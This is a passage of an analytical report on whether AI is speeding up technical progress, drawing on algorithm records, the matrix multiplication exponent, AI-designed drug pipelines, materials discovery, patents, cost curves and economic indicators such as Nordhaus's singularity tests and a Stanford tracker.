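Another possible reason is that some kinds of discovery are harder for AI, either because companies have trained models less on them or because of the nature of the problem. The nature of the problem could matter because every new flaw adds to the count, whereas a new algorithm counts only if it beats all earlier ones. If the results of attempts to improve an algorithm follow a bell curve, the best of 1,000 attempts will on average be 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100,000 will be 4.4. A hundred times as much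 work therefore increases the record's distance above the mean by only about a third. The same increase in work on searching a large program for flaws could find up to a hundred times as many, at least until the easy ones ran out.

If the gap comes from a lack of training, new models should close it within a generation or two, even on a fixed budget. If setting records is inherently hard, the gap should persist, and progress will depend more on new ideas than on the number of attempts.

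METR's third possible explanation is secrecy. AI companies have good reasons to hide better training methods, though they sometimes announce the gains. In 2025, for example, Google DeepMind said its AlphaEvolve system had made one step of its training software 23 percent faster, which cut the total training time of its Gemini models by 1 percent. Secrecy could explain why nanoGPT and CIFAR-10 show so little acceleration. It doesn't explain the results for Stockfish, whose code is public, or Gurobi, which wants customers to know how fast its product is. If secrecy were the main reason, progress on those two should be accelerating while the pace of public AI research stayed flat.

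The last possible explanation is poor data. Algorithm records are set only a few times a year, too few to form a smooth series like the thousands of security flaws found each month, so an acceleration would be harder to see. Sparse data probably explains the results for the Hutter Prize and Gurobi, though again not for Stockfish. Money and the difficulty of setting records seem the most likely causes of the gap. Only a well-funded attempt to improve a program like Stockfish with AI would separate their effects.

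### How a flat series jumped in seven weeks

METR's verdict on matrix multiplication was "no acceleration". It was correct when METR published it, and seven weeks later it was obsolete.

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly in graphics, scientific simulation and AI. The method taught in school needs n³ multiplications for two matrices with n rows and n columns. In 1969, Volker Strassen divided each matrix into four blocks and found a way to multiply them with seven block multiplications instead of eight. Repeating this within each block reduces the total to about n^2.807, because 2^2.807 is about 7. For matrices with 1,024 rows, this takes about 282 million multiplications instead of 1.07 billion, according to Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones*.

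The matrix multiplication exponent, ω, is the lowest power that any method can approach as n grows. It cannot be below 2, because the answer has n² entries to fill in, and the usual conjecture was that it is exactly 2. These were the best proved upper limits:

| Date | Upper limit on ω |
|---|---|
| 1969 | 2.8074 |
| 1990 | 2.3755 |
| 2024 | 2.371339 |
| August 17, 2026 | 2.371177 |
| September 24, 2026 | 2.258 |
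| October 2, 2026 | 2.25 |

*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) reported the August step three days after METR's survey. That step lowered the limit by only 0.00016, with about 40 percent of the gain coming from AlphaEvolve, which was too little to cast doubt on METR's verdict at the time. An OpenAI model then produced the last two steps, whose dates appear in the references of *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026). Together they lowered the limit by 0.12, about 50 times as much as all the improvements from 2010 to 2024 combined. The jump is less extraordinary compared with the field's early years. From 1969 to 1990 people lowered the limit by about 0.02 a year, and at that pace the reduction OpenAI's model made in weeks would have taken about six years.

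More effort on the old method would not have been enough. According to a problem list's page on *Matrix Multiplication*, researchers had already shown that even broad generalisations of the method could not prove an exponent below about 2.3078. That October, *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026) refined the old method further, lowering the upper bound on the exponent by 0.00002.

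OpenAI's method starts from polynomials, which are cheap to multiply. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, explains the central trick in a simpler version. Suppose you need to multiply the same polynomial A by each of P₁, P₂ and so on up to P₍c+1₎, which would normally take c + 1 multiplications. Form c combinations instead:

E₁ = P₁ − z·P₂, E₂ = P₂ − z·P₃, and so on.

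If you multiply each combination by A, shift the results by successive powers of z and add them, the middle terms cancel, leaving A·P₁ − z^c·A·P₍c+1₎. When c is large enough, these two products do not overlap, so you can read off A·P₁ and then work out the others one at a time. This gives c + 1 products from c multiplications, but there is no real saving yet because each combination is slightly longer than the original polynomials. The sum also has a gap of zeros between its two ends, which can hold an extra product, or part of one, so c multiplications give c + 2 results.

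Repeating the trick in many variables multiplies the saving, and a further construction turns the polynomials into matrices. For any fixed c, the method can reach every exponent above

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

With c = 10 this is about 2.367, already better than the old record. With c = 100 it is 2.261, and as c grows it approaches (3/2) × (3/2), or 9/4.

Outside researchers took up the result within weeks. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, re-proved it for every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. They also showed that no combination of OpenAI's ingredients could give anything lower than 9/4.

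That left open whether another method could do better. On November 24, OpenAI released a proof that none can. Any exact method needs at least half of n^(9/4) multiplications or divisions, even if additions and subtractions aren't counted, so ω is exactly 9/4. The proof concerns networks of operations that check whether a list contains any repeats. If an exponent below 9/4 were possible, one could merge many such networks into one too small to do the job. According to Kasanmascheff in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, Scott Aaronson was most surprised that anyone could prove any limit above 2.

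The November paper also contained a major result that OpenAI had not announced, which Ryan Williams of MIT and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed while reading it. The paper proves that a circuit of logic gates that checks a list for repeats must grow faster than the list. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) reports that, according to Williams, researchers had made essentially no progress on such questions since the early 1970s, and that Zamir thinks the result may matter more than the one about matrices. This is a new difficulty for surveys like METR's, because a count of announced discoveries misses those that nobody has yet noticed in a long AI-written proof.

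None of this makes computers faster yet. The exponent describes how the work grows for extremely large matrices and ignores any fixed factor. Pass calls his algorithm "galactic" because those factors are enormous. Even if the factor were only 10 billion, the new method would overtake Strassen's only for matrices with about 10^18 rows and some 10^36 entries, far more than all the world's computers could store. On real machines, speed also depends on how quickly data moves in and out of memory and how well the work divides among many processors. The November result is a limit on what engineers can do.

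A 13 percent gain in Gurobi's speed therefore matters more for technology output today than the fall in ω from 2.37 to 2.25. The fall in ω is good evidence that AI can find deep new methods, but not that software is improving faster. The exponent is also of no further use as an indicator, since it will never fall again.

### What a spreading acceleration would look like

With the exponent settled, six of METR's algorithm series remain. A good year in one of them would prove little, but several having good years together would be much stronger evidence. If each has a one in ten chance of an unusually good year by luck, the chance that three or more do in the same year is 1.6 percent.

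Reasonable thresholds would be a gain of more than 100 Elo points in a year for Stockfish, and two successive Gurobi releases that are each at least 30 percent faster than the one before. For nanoGPT, AI contributions would have to account for most of the training time saved in a year, and the total saving would have to exceed what people achieved in a year without AI. If Stockfish is still gaining about 50 points a year at the end of 2027 despite a serious, well-funded attempt to improve it with AI, that would be evidence against the acceleration having spread, though much weaker evidence if nobody had made such an attempt.

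Flaw counts will be harder to interpret. Old programs contain a limited number of mistakes, so the counts could fall even while AI improves, as with famous problems in mathematics. One useful check would be to have each new model search the same version of OpenSSL after earlier models have searched it. If the new models still found many serious flaws, AI's ability to find flaws would be growing faster than the supply was running out. The number of flaws that attackers exploit will also matter more. If that number fell while the amount of software kept growing, defenders would be gaining more from AI than attackers.

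A speedup in all of these series would still be evidence only about fields where checking a result takes little time or effort. METR points out that progress in other fields can rarely be measured by a single number. One exception is the price of manufactured goods. The Santa Fe Performance Curve Database records how the unit costs of 66 technologies fell over time, but the series in METR's survey end in 2013. Extending them to the present would show whether those costs have begun to fall faster than they did before modern AI.

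## Whether the speed-up has reached medicines, materials and patents

If slow experiments hold inventions back, medicine should be among the last fields to speed up. The delay in medicine is easy to measure because regulators record when a drug enters human trials and when it reaches the market.

### From target to approval

A drug project starts with a target, usually a protein involved in a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on it and test the best candidates in cells and animals. The drug then goes through three phases of human trials. The first is small and tests safety and dose, the second is larger and looks for signs that the drug works, and the third compares it with the alternative in hundreds or thousands of patients.

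The table puts together the preclinical time from Hindustan Times' *An AI revolution in drugmaking is under way*, the trial lengths that AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* takes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the pass rates for 2014–2023 from Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*

| Stage | Usual time | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|
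| Preclinical work | 3 to 5 years | |
| Phase 1, 20 to 100 people | Several months | 47% |
| Phase 2, up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | 28% |
| Phase 3, 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 55% |
| Regulator's review | 6 to 10 months | 92% |

Clinical development takes longer than the trials themselves because companies also spend time between trials. *Clinical development times for innovative drugs* (Brown, Wobst and colleagues, 2022) found a median of 8.3 years from the first human trial to approval for 405 drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2020, with no trend over the decade. The data company IQVIA, which measures clinical development differently, puts it at 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025 (Applied Clinical Trials, *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success*, 2026). Finding enough patients for a trial took 16.3 months in 2025, up from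 14.9. The gaps between trials also grew by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026).

The slow part of drug development got slower in 2025, but the early part does seem to be getting faster. In *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026), a Reuters story republished by Ya Libnan, Novartis says its average time from the start of a project to a drug candidate has fallen from three years to between 18 months and two years. Novo Nordisk used to need about eight rounds of designing, making and testing molecules, each lasting eight weeks. It now needs three rounds of four weeks, which cuts the total from about 64 weeks to 12. These are the companies' own before-and-after comparisons, and they may include gains from better data or easier projects.

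If the claims are right, AI cuts preclinical work from four years to 15 months. With ten years of clinical development, the total would fall from 14 years to 11.25, making the whole process 1.24 times as fast. The increase in clinical development time between 2024 and 2025 would by itself cancel 40 percent of that saving.

### Approvals, and a record that would prove nothing

The FDA's main drug centre approved 50 new drugs in 2021, then 37, 55, 50 and 46 over the next four years, according to *CDER approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, half for rare diseases* (Eglovitch, 2026). It approved its 46th drug of 2026 on October 9, according to the FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026). At that pace the year would end with about 60, more than any of the previous five. If approvals varied randomly around their recent average of 48, about one year in twenty would have at least 60.

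AI-led discovery could hardly have caused such a record, so the record is weak evidence of a takeoff. A drug approved in 2026 after the median time in trials would have entered them in about 2018. At most, AI could have helped with the last steps, such as preparing the application.

Companies worldwide launched 79 new drug substances in 2025 and 388 over five years. The IQVIA Institute expects 70 to 80 a year for the next five years, based on the drugs already in late-stage trials and past success rates. The forecast implies no acceleration in launches before 2031, and it looks fairly safe because nearly every drug that could launch by then already exists.

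A few exceptional drugs could be approved sooner. The fastest in Brown and colleagues' data, the lung cancer drug osimertinib, took 984 days from first human trial to approval. A drug designed by AI in 2026 would be approved between late 2029 and early 2030 if it entered trials after 12 to 18 months of preclinical work and then matched osimertinib's time. At the usual speed, it would be approved between 2035 and 2037.

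The second-fastest drug partly supports Amodei's argument that effective drugs can have short trials. Elexacaftor, for cystic fibrosis, took 1,043 days without the FDA's accelerated approval, which typically saves about three years. But it was the company's fourth drug for the disease, and the earlier ones had each taken more than 2,000 days. Brown and colleagues attribute the speed to experience and reduced regulatory uncertainty, advantages that a company new to a disease would not have.

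### The drugs AI has helped to design

No drug discovered or designed by AI had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The number in trials depends on how much of the work AI must do for a drug to count, and there is no agreed standard.

*Development and application of artificial intelligence in traditional Chinese medicine* lists 102 AI drug programmes as of 2023, with 56 in Phase 1, 41 in Phase 2 and 5 in Phase 3. A later count by Haque and Sai-Palm, in *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, found 117 candidates. According to IntuitionLabs, 60 of these had completed Phase 1 and only 8 had completed Phase 2. By March 2026 the number had risen to 129, according to Ya Libnan. At that growth rate, about 16 percent a year, the pipeline would take almost five years to double. The Business Times' *AI for life science* gives a higher figure, roughly 175, but IntuitionLabs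 warns that totals of that size rely on publishers' own classifications. Much of the apparent surge from 102 to 175 comes from the change of definition.

The AI-linked drug closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda. In two Phase 3 trials, 69 to 71 percent of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, against 11 to 13 percent on placebo. The FDA should decide in the first quarter of 2027. Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered the drug, rejects the label "first AI drug", though journalists will probably use it. Nimbus identified the compound in 2020 using both molecular physics simulations and machine learning, and the drug's target was already well known. Approval would therefore be very weak evidence about the AI of 2026.

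Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is a stronger example. Insilico Medicine used AI systems to propose both its biological target and the molecule. In a Phase 2 trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres in 12 weeks on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on placebo. This result is encouraging, but the trial was small and short. A Phase 3 trial with about 320 patients began in September 2026, and its main results should come in October 2029.

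Insilico began looking for the drug in 2019 and had a candidate after 18 months, compared with the usual four and a half years, according to Hindustan Times. AI saved about three years at the beginning, but even if all goes well, the drug won't be approved until 2029 or 2030, ten or eleven years after the search began.

A third candidate, GB-0895, is an antibody for severe asthma that Generate Biomedicines optimised with AI. It is in two Phase 3 trials of 786 people each, with results due in late 2028 or early 2029. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of Google DeepMind, has raised at least $7.7 billion but has not tested a drug in people, according to BioSpace's *Summit’s rejection, Isomorphic’s record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer’s in the spotlight*. Its head, Demis Hassabis, said in January that he expected the first human trials by the end of 2026. In November the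 company said only that it was "gearing up for clinical trials".

### Whether these drugs succeed more often

AI could also raise output by increasing the share of drug candidates that win approval. The most quoted estimate comes from the Goldman Sachs report *Byte-ology*. According to fasterplease, in *Must AI cure cancer?*, the report found an overall success rate of about 10 percent for roughly 100 AI-developed candidates, against 6 percent historically. Regulators have approved none of these drugs, so the 10 percent figure cannot be an observed approval rate and must depend on some assumption about the later stages.

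Chancellor's rates show how easily one can arrive at it. The chance that a drug entering Phase 1 reaches the market is the product of its chances at each step:

0.473 × 0.280 × 0.550 × 0.918 = 6.7%.

If only the Phase 1 rate rises, to 75 percent, the product becomes 10.6 percent. If Phase 1 rises to 85 percent and Phase 2 to 40 percent, it becomes 17 percent, close to the 18 percent that the data firm PitchBook considers possible, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. Both forecasts therefore depend on the early gains holding up in Phase 3, where there is hardly any evidence yet.

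The higher Phase 1 success rate of AI-designed molecules is unlikely to be luck. *Redefining drug discovery* reports that 21 of 24 such molecules had passed by the end of 2023. The historical rate is 40 to 65 percent, and even at 65 percent, 21 or more of 24 ordinary drugs would pass only about 1 percent of the time. But the gain may not come from better design. Much of the data comes from the companies. Most AI programmes also address well-understood biology, where safety problems are rarer, an objection that *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* attributes to Bender and colleagues.

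A high pass rate in Phase 1 isn't always a good sign. The industry-wide rate fell from over 75 percent in 2006–2008 to below 40 percent in 2021–2023, partly because companies now use the phase to look for early signs that a drug works and drop weak candidates before the expensive trials. A young company with only one drug has a strong incentive to keep testing it even if the early results are weak.

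*IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) gives the best answer to these objections. IQVIA compared a vetted set of AI-enabled programmes at small companies with other programmes at similar companies. In the AI group, 75 percent of programmes passed Phase 1, well above the rate in the comparison group, and the AI group then did as well as the comparison group in Phase 2. If the AI companies had merely been letting weak drugs through Phase 1, more of those drugs should have failed in Phase 2. However, the set is small, and industry-wide success rates did not change.

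Phase 2 matters most because it is where most drugs fail for lack of effect. PitchBook's 40 percent success rate is higher than the usual 28 or 29 percent, but it seems to come from four successes in ten trials. Ten ordinary drugs would produce at least four successes about 30 percent of the time. It takes around 90 completed trials to distinguish a true rate of 40 percent from one of 28 percent with reasonable confidence, and Haque and Sai-Palm found eight candidates that had completed Phase 2.

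Better molecules can solve only part of the problem in Phase 2. In Hindustan Times' *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs*, Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company Insitro, compares a drug to a key and its target to a lock. AI is getting better at making keys, but most drugs that fail do fit their locks, which turn out to be the wrong ones. This is consistent with IQVIA's data, in which most of the AI-enabled programmes studied used AI to design a molecule for a known target and relatively few used it to find a new target.

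### Failures, and a way to predict them

Several AI-designed drugs have already failed. Recursion Pharmaceuticals reported that its drug REC-994 had limited efficacy, and Exscientia stopped a cancer programme after a competitor's data suggested that the approach didn't work well, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*. The Japanese company Chugai dropped its only AI-assisted antibody in January 2026 and told Fierce Biotech that the decision had nothing to do with its AI tool (*Chugai drops only AI-assisted antibody from pipeline*). That may be true, but companies that credit AI with their successes should also count failures like this one.

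The late-stage failure that got the most attention in November 2026 was Xanamem, an Alzheimer's drug that the Australian company Actinogen Medical developed with older methods. In a trial of 247 people, its benefit over placebo after 36 weeks was 0.10 points on a dementia scale, too little to distinguish from chance, according to BioSpace's *Actinogen’s sole drug fails pivotal Alzheimer’s study, sinking stock 80%*. The company pointed instead to a 30 percent slowing of decline in patients over 75. Companies often find such a subgroup after a failed trial, and it usually takes a new trial to learn whether the effect is real. Many drugs reach this stage and turn out to have little effect. Actinogen does not present Xanamem as an AI drug, so its failure is not evidence against AI.

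AI might help to spot such drugs in advance. In July, the Copenhagen start-up BioinvestGPT gave Reuters its forecasts for several large trials before the results were known. The company was right about five of the first six, including the failure of a Novartis drug for muscular dystrophy, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*. Tossing a coin would get at least five of six right about 11 percent of the time, so this is weak evidence so far, but it is the right kind of test and easy to repeat. Forty more forecasts, made before the results and mostly correct, would be much better evidence than any company's account of its own productivity, and could be available by 2028.

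Even optimists inside the drug industry expect gains far smaller than the tenfold acceleration of medicine in Amodei's forecast. Vas Narasimhan, who runs Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board, thinks that within a decade AI could cut average development time from 12 years to about 8, and hopes it could raise the share of drugs that win approval from 8 to 12 percent. If the same number of drugs entered trials, the higher success rate would mean 1.5 times as many approvals, perhaps 70 a year in the United States.

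### Materials that exist only on a computer

Claims about new materials often fail to distinguish between a structure that a computer predicts, a sample that somebody has made, and a product on sale. In 2023, Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind published predictions of 2.2 million new crystal structures from a system called GNoME. They judged about 381,000 of these to be stable, meaning they should not break down into a mixture of other compounds. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures, or about one for every 500 on the stable list.

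Predicting that a compound is stable doesn't show how to make it or what it could be used for. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the GNoME results in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful.

Automated laboratories are supposed to close the gap between predicting new materials and making them. At the A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, robots mixed powders, heated them in furnaces and recorded how the products scattered X-rays. Software interpreted the results and chose the next recipe. In 2023, Szymanski and colleagues reported that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

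Leeman and colleagues re-examined the data the following year and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They thought about two thirds of the supposed successes were probably known compounds in which atoms of different elements share the same positions at random. The computer had predicted ordered versions, with every atom in a fixed place, and ordered and disordered versions can give very similar X-ray patterns. The robots sped up a slow physical step by making dozens of samples in under three weeks. Identifying the samples was the next bottleneck, and it still needed expert chemists.

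The automated protein experiments that Smith described are a more practical success, but they only made a known product cheaper. New kinds of material take far longer to reach the market. The US government's Materials Genome Initiative, launched in 2011 to shorten the process, estimated that it usually takes 10 to 20 years to get from first research to first use. At that speed, a material discovered in 2026 would reach the market between 2036 and 2046. New compounds confirmed by independent chemists could start to accumulate much earlier, because making a powder takes days.

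### The delay built into patents

Patents cover every industry, but they are a slow measure of invention. An application normally stays secret for 18 months after the first filing, and examiners usually take two years or more to decide whether to grant it. If a company made an invention in mid-2026 and filed at the end of the year, outsiders could read the application in mid-2028, and the patent might be granted in 2029.

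The World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, counted about 3.7 million patent applications worldwide in 2024, about 5 percent more than in 2023. The US patent office granted about 324,000 patents for inventions in 2024, but most were based on applications from 2022 or earlier, so they cover research done before ChatGPT's release or just after it.

Totals of patent applications are published before the applications themselves, and the worldwide total for 2026 should appear in late 2027. A jump in that total would be the first patent evidence available but also the weakest, since AI makes applications easy to write. In medicine, even a good patent is only an early step toward a drug. Drug Store News' *IQVIA 2025 report sizes trends new drug launches other areas* gives a median of 14 years from first patent filing to launch for drugs that reached the American market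 in 2024.

### Whether anything has become cheaper faster

Prices avoid some of these problems, because a product that costs half as much for the same performance has improved regardless of what is written about it. A price-performance curve plots the cost of a fixed unit, such as a watt of solar panel capacity, over time. For many technologies the cost falls by a similar percentage each year, so the curve is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The 66 series in the Santa Fe database end in 2013, so they make a good baseline from before modern AI.

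Time may be the wrong thing to plot cost against, however. Under Wright's law, named after an engineer who studied aircraft production, cost depends on experience:

C = a × x^(−w),

where x is the total number of units ever made and a and w are constants. If w is 0.32, every doubling of x cuts the cost by 20 percent. When cumulative production doubles every three years, cost falls by about 7 percent a year. When a building boom shortens the doubling to 18 months, it falls by about 14 percent a year, although nobody has become any better at inventing. A fair test for AI therefore asks whether cost has fallen faster than the growth in production would explain.

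Skipping this step would be misleading for solar panels, whose prices fell by nearly half in 2023, far more than in a normal year, because Chinese factories were making more panels than buyers wanted. Battery prices have been erratic too. BloombergNEF's annual survey found that the average price of a lithium-ion pack rose by 7 percent in 2022, then fell by 14, 20 and 8 percent in the next three years, to $108 per kilowatt-hour in 2025. With swings that large, the formula for noisy growth rates implies that it would take about eight years to confirm that prices were falling 10 percentage points a year faster than before. Neither solar nor battery prices show a break from trend attributable to AI.

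Gene sequencing is an example of a clear break in the trend of a physical technology. The US genome institute estimates that reading one human genome cost about $7 million in late 2007 and less than $8,000 four years later. The cost fell roughly 900-fold because machines began to read millions of DNA fragments at once. Halving every two years would have cut it only fourfold. The break was visible without statistical analysis, and it happened without modern AI. But it did little to increase the number of new medicines in the following years, because sequencing was only one step in developing a drug.

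Drug development has been getting more expensive for decades. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research fell about 80-fold after inflation, according to Exame's *Como a IA pode reduzir o custo e o tempo* (2026). The consultancy Deloitte, which follows 20 large companies, put the average cost of a new drug at $2.67 billion in 2025, up from $2.23 billion in 2024. If AI were already making the whole process more productive, the effect ought to show in measures like this one, but the cost rose about 20 percent in the latest year.

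### When each series could move

The dates below assume that AI began to speed up research in 2026. The last column gives the readings that would count against an acceleration for each series. These thresholds are rough judgements, and a recession or a change in regulation could invalidate any of them.

| Series | Earliest year for a signal | Reading that would count against |
|---|---|---|
| New drugs entering Phase 1 | 2027 | No more starts in 2028 than in 2025 |
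| Time to enrol patients in trials | 2027 | Still about 16 months in 2029 |
| Phase 2 success of AI-designed drugs | 2029 | Below 30% after 90 or more trials |
| New drug approvals | Late 2029 for rare cases, about 2035 for the total | Still about 50 a year in the US in 2037 |
| New materials, independently confirmed | 2027 | Only a handful a year by 2029 |
| New materials in products | 2036 | No major product by the mid-2040s |
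| Patent applications | Late 2027 | No rise in total filings by the 2028 figures |
| Patent grants | 2029 | More filings, but no more grants by 2031 |
| Battery and solar costs | About 2030 | No faster fall per doubling of production by 2035 |

The first row deserves the most attention because it covers the stage before the slow trials begin. If AI halves the time needed to produce a drug candidate, the same laboratories should be able to produce about twice as many. Yet in most areas of medicine, companies started slightly fewer trials in 2025 than in 2024. Haque expects a sharp rise within one to three years. If it hasn't come by the end of 2028, the length of trials won't explain why. Either AI saved less time than the companies say, or the companies lacked the money or the good targets to use the savings.

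## Productivity, interest rates and other economic signs

An invention that people use eventually changes what the economy produces or what things cost. Economic statistics therefore cover every field at once, whereas researchers have to follow drugs, materials and patents separately. If AI were speeding up technology in every field, productivity, profits and interest rates should in time move outside their usual ranges.

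### Nordhaus's six tests

The best-known list of such signs comes from William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics at Yale. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) defined the singularity as the moment when information technology and AI "cross some boundary", after which improvements cascade through the economy and growth rises rapidly.

Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy* describes one researcher's search for an acceleration in what people buy and in how firms produce. He first asked whether fast-improving products such as games, films and computers will eventually absorb most spending. If such products improve by 20 percent a year and make up 5 percent of spending, they add one percentage point to growth. At half of all spending, they would add ten points. But if their share of spending falls as they get cheaper, they will add less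 to growth, even if they keep improving quickly.

In production, the question is how easily capital (machines, buildings and software) can replace labour. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, here between capital and labour rather than between tasks. In the usual model, the ratio of capital's income to labour's income changes in proportion to

(effective capital per worker)^((σ − 1)/σ).

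Suppose capital earns a third of all income and effective capital per worker doubles. If σ is 1.25, capital's share rises to 36 percent. If σ is 0.5, it falls to 20 percent, because workers are now scarce relative to machines. As capital per worker keeps growing, capital's share approaches 100 percent only if σ is above 1. Output then becomes nearly proportional to capital, and machines can produce more machines without a matching increase in workers.

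In *Failed Singularity Model*, the economist Robin Hanson describes a simulation by Nordhaus that sets σ at 1.25 and assumes that capital improves by 10 percent a year. Growth accelerates in the simulation even though the rate of innovation stays constant.

Nordhaus's six tests follow from this model. The last column shows what the Stanford Digital Economy Lab did with each test when it built its own tracker in 2026.

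| Sign of an approaching singularity | Reasoning | In the Lab's tracker? |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Otherwise workers limit output however many machines there are | No: timely, consistent estimates are hard to maintain and interpret |
| Productivity growth rises | Each worker uses ever more capable machines | Yes |
| Capital's share of income rises | Machines do more of the work, so their owners earn more of the income | Yes |
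| Capital grows faster than output | Cheaper machines accumulate quickly | No: the ratio could rise at first and fall later, once each machine produces more |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Computers and software drive the growth | Yes |
| Official accounts miss more productivity growth | Many digital products are free or improve in ways that price statistics overlook | No: regular estimates are hard to find, though the Lab plans to add its own |

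Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Hanson notes that for four of the six predictions, the trend ran in the opposite direction. Productivity growth, for example, had been slowing. Capital's share of income and information capital's share of all capital were moving in the predicted direction, but so slowly that, at their past rates, a singularity would be a century or more away.

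### Twelve indicators and how the Lab scores them

The Lab launched its Takeoff Tracker on June 10, 2026, and by July had renamed it the Transformation Tracker. It covers 12 American series. These were the readings on July 1:

| Indicator | Evidence of a takeoff |
|---|---|
| Growth of output | Neutral |
| Growth of total factor productivity | Neutral |
| Growth of labour productivity | Neutral |
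| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild |
| Capital's share of income | Strong |
| Capital's share along the supply chain, electronics | Neutral |
| Capital's share along the supply chain, highest of any industry | Neutral |
| Information processing equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild |
| Software as a share of software and research assets | Mild |
| Software and research as a share of all business assets | Strong |
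| Growth of energy consumption | Neutral |
| Growth of electricity generation | Mild |

To illustrate the two supply-chain measures, suppose a $100 device costs $20 in assembly wages and $70 in parts, leaving $10 for the assembler's owners. If the parts makers pay $40 to workers and $30 to owners of capital, capital's share of the device is 40 percent. At 100 percent, machines would be making electronics from start to finish without paid labour. Neither measure is rising, which counts against the view that machines have begun to reproduce themselves.

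To score a series, the Lab fits a straight line to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and measures how far and how persistently the series departs from that line. It then simulates many possible paths after 2019 and compares the latest year's average with them. A reading at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations counts as strong evidence, one between the 80th and 95th as mild, one at or below the 20th as contradictory, and any other as neutral.

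The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's count at launch was two strong indicators, three mild and seven neutral. The July update moved real interest rates from neutral to mild. The Lab's research note *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), revised on August 10, still gives the May count, which is the same as at launch. In each version, the Lab concludes that the evidence is not decisive.

Some high readings would occur by chance. If nothing had changed and the 12 series were independent, on average about 0.6 of them would fall in the strong category and 1.8 in the mild one, and the two categories together would contain six or more about 2 percent of the time. But the series overlap: three of them measure information or research assets, so a single boom in computers and software could lift all three. The true probability of six or more is therefore higher than 2 percent, and estimating how much higher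 would require modelling how the series move together.

### Two strong readings that began before AI

A more serious problem is the baseline. The Lab holds each series' trend flat from 2010 instead of extending it to the present, so a series that kept rising as before counts as evidence of a takeoff.

If a series has always risen by 0.3 points a year and scatters around its trend by 1 point, it will reach the 95th percentile of a flat baseline once it is about 1.6 points above its 2010 level. That happens in 2016, six years before ChatGPT. The same series would stand out from its old trend, extended forward, only if its growth sped up.

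The Lab deliberately chose the flat baseline. In a takeoff, capital's share should keep rising towards 100 percent, so a continued rise is at least consistent with one. A series that had been falling also should not score well merely because it falls more slowly. But whatever raised capital's share before 2019 could keep raising it without AI, so the reading is weak evidence of a takeoff.

The Lab describes both strong readings, capital's share and the software and research share, as continuing their historical upward trends. They closely resemble the two signs that were already moving in the direction expected of a singularity when Nordhaus concluded that one was not near. On the three of his tests that the Lab kept, the 2026 results are much the same as his, with capital's share and information capital up and no break in productivity growth.

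In newer data, workers' share of output in the nonfarm business sector fell to 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses a broader measure, pay and benefits as a share of all domestic income. On that measure, 2026 could be the only year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half.

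Workers' share of income has been falling for a long time, so a record low is to be expected. The AI boom can also lower that share without replacing any workers, because companies that sell chips and computing make large profits. The case for automation as a cause would be stronger if the decline steepened after 2022, and steepened most in industries that use AI heavily rather than in those that sell it.

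### Young workers in exposed jobs

Nordhaus considered substitution between information and conventional inputs the key question, but the tracker leaves out his test of how easily capital replaces labour. Payroll data partly make up for this omission. The Lab also follows 25,000 firms that employed 4.6 million workers in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and groups occupations by how much of their work AI could affect.

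Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment has since shrunk by 3.8 percent a year in the most exposed occupations and grown by 2.0 percent a year in the least exposed. By April 2026, this amounted to a fall of about 12 percent in the first group and a rise of 7 percent in the second. Among workers of all ages the gap is small: employment grew by 1.1 percent a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0 percent in the least exposed. Young workers did worse in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI, but not in those where people mostly work alongside it.

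This is consistent with AI replacing beginners first, but the cause is disputed. The Lab cites Humlum and Vestergaard, who found the same age pattern in Denmark but no link to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. Lambert and Schindler found that exposure to remote work could explain the fall in junior hiring.

Early-career workers are also a small group, making up 7.4 percent of employment in the sample. If 38 percent of them work in the most exposed occupations, the same share as for workers generally, a gap of 5.8 percentage points a year would change total employment by less than 0.2 percent a year. That would be almost invisible in national output, though it would matter a great deal to the workers affected.

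### What interest rates say about expectations

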